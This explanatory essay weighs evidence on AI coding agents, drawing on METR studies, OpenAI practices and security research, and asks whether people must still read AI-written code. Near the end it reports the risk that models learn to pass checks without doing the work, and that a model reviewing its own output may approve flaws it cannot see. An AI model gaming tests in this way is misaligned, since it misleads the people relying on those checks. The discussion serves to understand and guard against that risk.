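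However, a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures, and progress is uneven. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Brockman gave much of the explanation in April, when he told Kantrowitz that AI companies had become very good at training models on "tasks that could be measured".

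He nevertheless put OpenAI "70-80%" of the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls such claims "a trillion-dollar delusion" and regards language models as deeply flawed imitators. That description fits the 2021 Codex model better than the later agents, which OpenAI trained by checking whether their code worked. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says that code can pass its tests without being secure, well designed or easy to maintain. The dispute over AGI is hard to settle because Brockman uses what he calls his own personal definition.

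AI companies adopted coding tools early and write a lot of code, so they are a natural place to look for gains in output. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was more positive a month later, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

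METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. In November, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI writes most of the code at both companies, so if both reports are roughly right, the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to how much a company has sped up.

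### Adoption outside OpenAI, and jobs

At Sequoia, Brockman extended the shift from 20% to 80% to "all computer work this year". OpenAI's own study suggests that most people were far from that in June 2026. Only about one in five or six people with an account from an employer or other organisation used Codex in a given month, and fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts did. Use was growing quickly in both groups. The forecast will almost certainly fail if Brockman meant the share of computer work that AI would actually do. If he meant the share that AI could do, as he did on the podcast, it may never be clear whether he was right.

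By September Brockman was describing a change in the job itself, telling Stratechery that software engineers were "all moving to being these higher-level managers". This seems true inside OpenAI. Drew Johnston, one of the economists who worked on the Codex study, had written no code by hand for a couple of months and said he spent much of his time feeling like a manager, though he manages nobody. Adoption was low outside the company, so most programmers probably couldn't have said the same that summer.

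Brockman also said that engineers were "working harder than ever", because time is lost when an agent sits idle. He meant this as a sign of enthusiasm, but it complicates claims about how much agents raise productivity. If a team ships twice as much but also works longer hours, the agents account for only part of the increase.

In the same interview he said that AI always takes "a little bit longer than you expect" to arrive. This is too vague to test, since it depends on what the listener expected, and it fits poorly with later events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress professionally, called the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic very unexpected. It put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had found too fast.

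His optimism about jobs is still in dispute. In 2021 he expected demand for programmers to rise as programming became easier, and in June 2025 he told swyx that AI would lead to "way more systems being built". The most relevant evidence is an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found no general loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The figure covers many occupations besides programming, and the gap does not by itself prove that AI caused it. Brockman could be right about total demand for programmers but wrong about beginners. If one engineer can direct ten agents, a company may well want more software and more experienced engineers, but have little reason to hire beginners for the small tasks from which those engineers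 once learned the trade.

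## Whether people must read the code that AI writes

In code review, a programmer usually reads a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes. Agents can now produce diffs much faster than people can read them, and programmers disagree about whether to slow the agents down or leave some of the code unread. OpenAI's staff have given several different answers.

### Reviewing and understanding every change

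When the Codex agent launched in May 2025, OpenAI considered it "essential for users to manually review and validate all agent-generated code" before merging or running it, even though the agent supplied logs and test results as evidence.

Brockman gave the company's staff similar rules in February 2026, in the post that set the targets for 31 March. Under the heading "Say no to slop", he asked teams to ensure that a human was accountable for any code they merged. Slop is AI-generated code that may work but is careless, bloated or hard to maintain. He asked reviewers to hold AI-written code to at least the standard they applied to human work, and to make sure that whoever submitted the code understood it, which takes more than knowing that the tests passed.

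Simon Willison, who co-created the web framework Django, makes a similar case from outside the company. In *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit*, Willison (2026) called it "wildly irresponsible" that a team at the security company StrongDM worked on the principles that nobody writes code and nobody reads it. He has his agents write a test before the code it will check. He then has them start the program and try the new feature, because a web server can fail to start even when every test passes. He holds programmers responsible if an agent produces 2,000 lines of bad code and they ignore it.

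Willison does not read all of the code himself, though. He lets the code for his small single-page tools stay messy, since they either work or they don't. For familiar kinds of task, he trusts an agent roughly as he once trusted other teams at a large company, whose code he read only when something broke. He cares most about reading code that people will have to maintain for years or whose failure would be serious.

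### Tests, automated review and limits in place of reading

In August 2025 a team at OpenAI started a new program in an empty repository and banned itself from writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The program had hundreds of users inside OpenAI, and Lopopolo estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

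People could review pull requests but did not have to. Other agents reviewed each change, and the agent that wrote it kept revising until the reviewing agents approved it. The team also divided the program into layers that could depend on each other only in a fixed order. Automatic checks rejected code that broke this order and gave the agent instructions for fixing it. Agents could run their own copy of the program, click through it and record videos before and after fixing a bug.

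The engineers chose the work, turned users' feedback into criteria for success, and checked that the results met them. Agents came to them when a decision needed human judgement. For a while the engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up slop, which must have involved looking at a lot of code. That took too much time, so they wrote their preferences down as rules and scheduled agents to find and repair violations. They could therefore read less code later partly because of what people had learned from it earlier.

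Lopopolo defends the light checks before merging by arguing that mistakes were easy to correct and waiting held up too much work. He grants that the same policy would be irresponsible on a project with less output. His reasoning suits an internal tool, where a broken button inconveniences some colleagues for an hour, but not software that could leak customers' records, because no later correction can undo the leak. He also does not know whether the program's structure will stay coherent over several years.

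At a conference in November 2026, Brian Yang, another OpenAI engineer, described a product with more at stake. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Codex agents built ChatGPT's advertising product without human-written code, using layered tests, sandboxes and batched pull request reviews. In Yang's abstract for QCon San Francisco (2026), agents carry out and verify the work while people own "intent, architecture, constraints, and release decisions". In his main example, agents sped up a slow part of the system. They measured its speed, tried a change, and ran tests to confirm that everything else still worked, repeating this until the improvement held.

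The product reached more than $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks, which is good evidence of demand but weak evidence about the code. Yang himself listed slop and unsafe actions by agents among the problems, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually. Being responsible for the decision to release code also doesn't determine how much of it anyone reads beforehand.

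Sottiaux, who leads Codex, goes further. In the September 2026 interview that 龙 summarises, he said that AI reviewers had become better than people at finding errors and security flaws. An AI security check runs on every pull request at OpenAI and blocks the merge if it finds a problem. Sottiaux wants people to discuss what a change is for and whether it is worth making, preferably before an agent writes the code. He thinks that once they agree on what a component must do and what must always be true of it, they needn't care much about what is inside.

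### Brockman's position and the chip design

OpenAI used one of its own models to help design Jalapeño, its in-house AI chip. Brockman told Stratechery that the model had produced some optimisations with about a month left before a deadline. The engineers knew the changes were correct but had not studied how they worked. They chose to spend the month getting more optimisations instead of studying the ones they had, and read the model's work afterwards. Many of the optimisations were already on the engineers' own list of ideas, but they would never have had time to get to them.

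Brockman thinks it is acceptable not to fully inspect some code or optimisations if there are "appropriate compensating controls", meaning other safeguards that make up for the lack of full inspection. But he considers it very important that a person understands the system and feels accountable for it.

Hardware is unusually well suited to this. An optimisation should make a circuit smaller or faster without changing what it computes, so engineers can check the new circuit against the old one. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs (about 3.4 × 10^38), which is too many to try, but chip engineers have software that can prove two such circuits always give the same output. They can also measure how much smaller or faster the new circuit is. Brockman said his colleagues had written the hardware design specifically to allow verification.

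A team adding a feature to ordinary software rarely has such a standard. It has no older version that already behaves correctly, and part of what it wants may not be written down. The software may also have to handle users, networks and other programs that behave in ways nobody listed in advance.

Taken literally, the February rules would forbid what the chip team did, because its engineers accepted changes they did not yet understand. Brockman could answer that they understood what the circuit had to do and why they could trust the check. That seems right for the chip, but in an ordinary pull request, a programmer may understand perfectly what she asked for and have no comparable proof that she got it. The two statements fit together best if programmers read the code by default and can make an exception when they have a very strong check. Lopopolo's experiment, published the same month as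 the rules, is harder to reconcile with them because its checks were mostly tests and other agents.

### What passing tests show

An automated test checks only particular cases. A sales-tax function that adds 20 to every price, instead of 20%, still turns 100 into 120, so it passes a test that uses a price of 100. Tests at other prices would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of them, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may not.

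METR has twice examined whether code that passes its tests is good enough to merge. For a report in August 2025, it gave 18 tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of the passing changes ready to merge because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and weak code quality. METR estimated that fixing a passing change would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

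The second study, from March 2026, was larger. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from the SWE-bench benchmark. They also reviewed human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore adjusted the results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes had untidy code, but others broke something else or did not properly solve the problem.

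The agents in this study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments as a human author would. The result is better evidence about the tests than about what agents can achieve with feedback. It also doesn't show how much the newest models have narrowed the gap.

The best available measure of that is FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. It grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in its comparison. The score can't be compared directly with METR's percentages because the benchmarks differ, but it shows that one of the strongest public models still often fell short of a maintainer's standard.

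Security flaws are particularly easy for ordinary tests to miss. A test may confirm that a user can log in with the right password without checking whether an attacker can get in another way. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, published in December 2025, Songwen Zhao and colleagues gave agents 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced code that worked for 61% of the requests but was also secure for only 10.5%, so more than four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw.

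As in the 2021 security study of Copilot, the researchers deliberately chose risky tasks where human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities, so the rate in everyday work is surely lower. The study is still strong evidence that a feature can pass its functional tests and be unsafe.

Maintainability takes longer to judge. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. After adopting Cursor, projects produced much more code, but only temporarily. Warnings from automatic code-checking tools rose by about 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by about 41%, and both increases lasted. These projects adopted early versions of the editor. Good rules and regular clean-up like Lopopolo's might well reduce the damage, but a team that looked only at its test results could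 easily have missed these problems.

### Machine-checked proofs and what they leave out

Formal verification gives a stronger guarantee than testing because it proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A computer checks each step of the proof. Historically, this has taken too much work for most software. Verifying the small core of the seL4 operating system took about 20 person-years.

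In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For example, it proved that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that they run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time).

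That rules out an important class of failures far more thoroughly than any set of tests could. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. A proof about memory errors also doesn't show that the library gives the right answers. An image library could pass and still turn every picture upside down. The comparison with seL4 needs care because the seL4 proof was more ambitious, showing that the code did what a detailed specification required.

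If proofs like these become easy to produce, people could safely leave much more code unread. Somebody would still have to read the property the computer proved and decide whether it was the one that mattered. This is fairly easy for memory errors, because no program should have them. For a payroll system, it could mean writing down every rule about overtime, tax and sick pay, and a proof that the code follows those rules would not reveal a mistake in the rules themselves.

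### Whether an AI reviewer misses the same errors

Automated review appeals to OpenAI partly because people can no longer read code as fast as agents write it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents soon produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, and that the code needs checking because nobody can assume such systems are trustworthy. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz said that OpenAI's model reviewed every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. The model performed much better with access to the whole repository than with only the diff.

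ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) adds that code authors inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that the reviewer is useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI trained it to favour precision, the share of its warnings that are right, over recall, the share of all bugs that it finds. If a change contains 20 bugs and the reviewer makes 10 comments, 9 of them correct, its precision is 90%, but it has found only 45% of the bugs. Developers will probably like this reviewer because it seldom wastes their time, and they may wrongly treat a lack of comments as approval.

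None of these figures supports Sottiaux's stronger claim that AI reviewers have surpassed people. A fair test would give people and models the same code changes, containing known bugs, and count how many each found. Sottiaux may well be right about errors that require tracing a long chain of dependencies, because a person gets tired and a model can keep searching.

OpenAI also used the same Codex model to write the code and to review it. A second look can still help, since the reviewer starts without the author's earlier reasoning and concentrates on finding faults. But a model that can't recognize a dangerous practice may use it in the code and then approve it. The podcaster and developer Conor Bronsdon, who thinks most engineers should stop reading diffs, has models from different companies review each other's work because, he said on The Enterprise AI Show's *Stop Reading the Diffs*, different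 model families have different blind spots. Several more checks follow that review, and he does the last one himself.

A second reviewer helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first misses 20 bugs in every 100. If the second misses a fifth of those, 4 remain, but if it shares many of the first one's mistakes, it might miss 15. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to share errors even when the models came from different companies. The study did not cover code review, so it doesn't show how many bugs a second reviewer would miss, but it suggests that a model from another company is less independent than Bronsdon's argument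 needs.

Models may also learn to pass a check without doing the work properly, a risk that Trębacz raised along with developers' over-reliance on AI review. StrongDM's partial answer, which Willison described in a separate post, was to keep its test scenarios outside the code that the agents worked on, so that the agents couldn't tailor their code to the tests. The scenarios still cover only what somebody thought to include.

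### Answering for code that nobody has read

Programmers are already accountable for a lot of code they have never read, including libraries written by strangers and the machine instructions that compilers produce from their programs. Few people think this is irresponsible, so Brockman's view that people can remain responsible for code without fully inspecting it is less radical than it sounds.

When a well-known library fails, however, someone probably understands it, and thousands of other users may already have run into the problem. A new program written by agents has neither advantage. Its owner can ask an agent to explain the failure, which will often be quicker than finding the engineer who wrote a five-year-old program. But the explanation may be wrong, and the owner may need to read the code to check it.

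A company can always name someone to blame, but that protects people only if the person knows what the system must never do, can tell when it has done it, and can stop it and undo the damage. Someone can do this for a chip optimisation or an internal website without reading every line of code. It is much harder for a system that handles medical records, where harm may go unnoticed for months. For such a system, Brockman's condition that a person understand it probably requires reading at least the code that controls access to the data.

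### Whether human review can keep up

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) points out that review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the Codex app, made the same complaint in the interview in Every's *Transcript*. Sottiaux added that people now review twice, first their own agents' code and then their colleagues'.

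The team in Lopopolo's experiment could have read all million lines of code only by giving up most of its speed. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, one pass takes 2,500 hours. Three engineers working 40 hours a week would need almost 21 weeks, about as long as the experiment lasted. They would have had no time left to direct the agents, and reading code that the agents later replaced would have taken even longer.

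Some agent work produces less code. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) reports that an engineer at an OpenAI event in December 2025 described an agent that had worked for seven hours, mostly on tests, and produced a diff of about 500 lines. At the same reading speed, a person could check that in an hour and a quarter. Teams can ask for small changes like this where errors would do serious damage and accept larger ones elsewhere.

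AI can also prepare code for a person to read, as it does for Osmani when he sorts incoming pull requests. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's API, described cutting review times from 10–15 minutes to 2–3 (*Engineers are becoming sorcerers*, Lenny's Podcast, 2026). At 400 lines an hour, a person can read 20 lines in three minutes, so someone who spends that long on a larger change is mostly judging the AI's account of it.

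Some teams are already reading less of their code. A graphic published by AI Engineer (2026) shows data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. With high use of AI, pull requests received 25% more review comments, but 31.3% more of them skipped review entirely. This association doesn't establish that AI caused the change, and Faros has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for measuring engineering teams. Still, few of those teams are likely to have spent months building controls like the ones in Lopopolo's experiment before they stopped reading.
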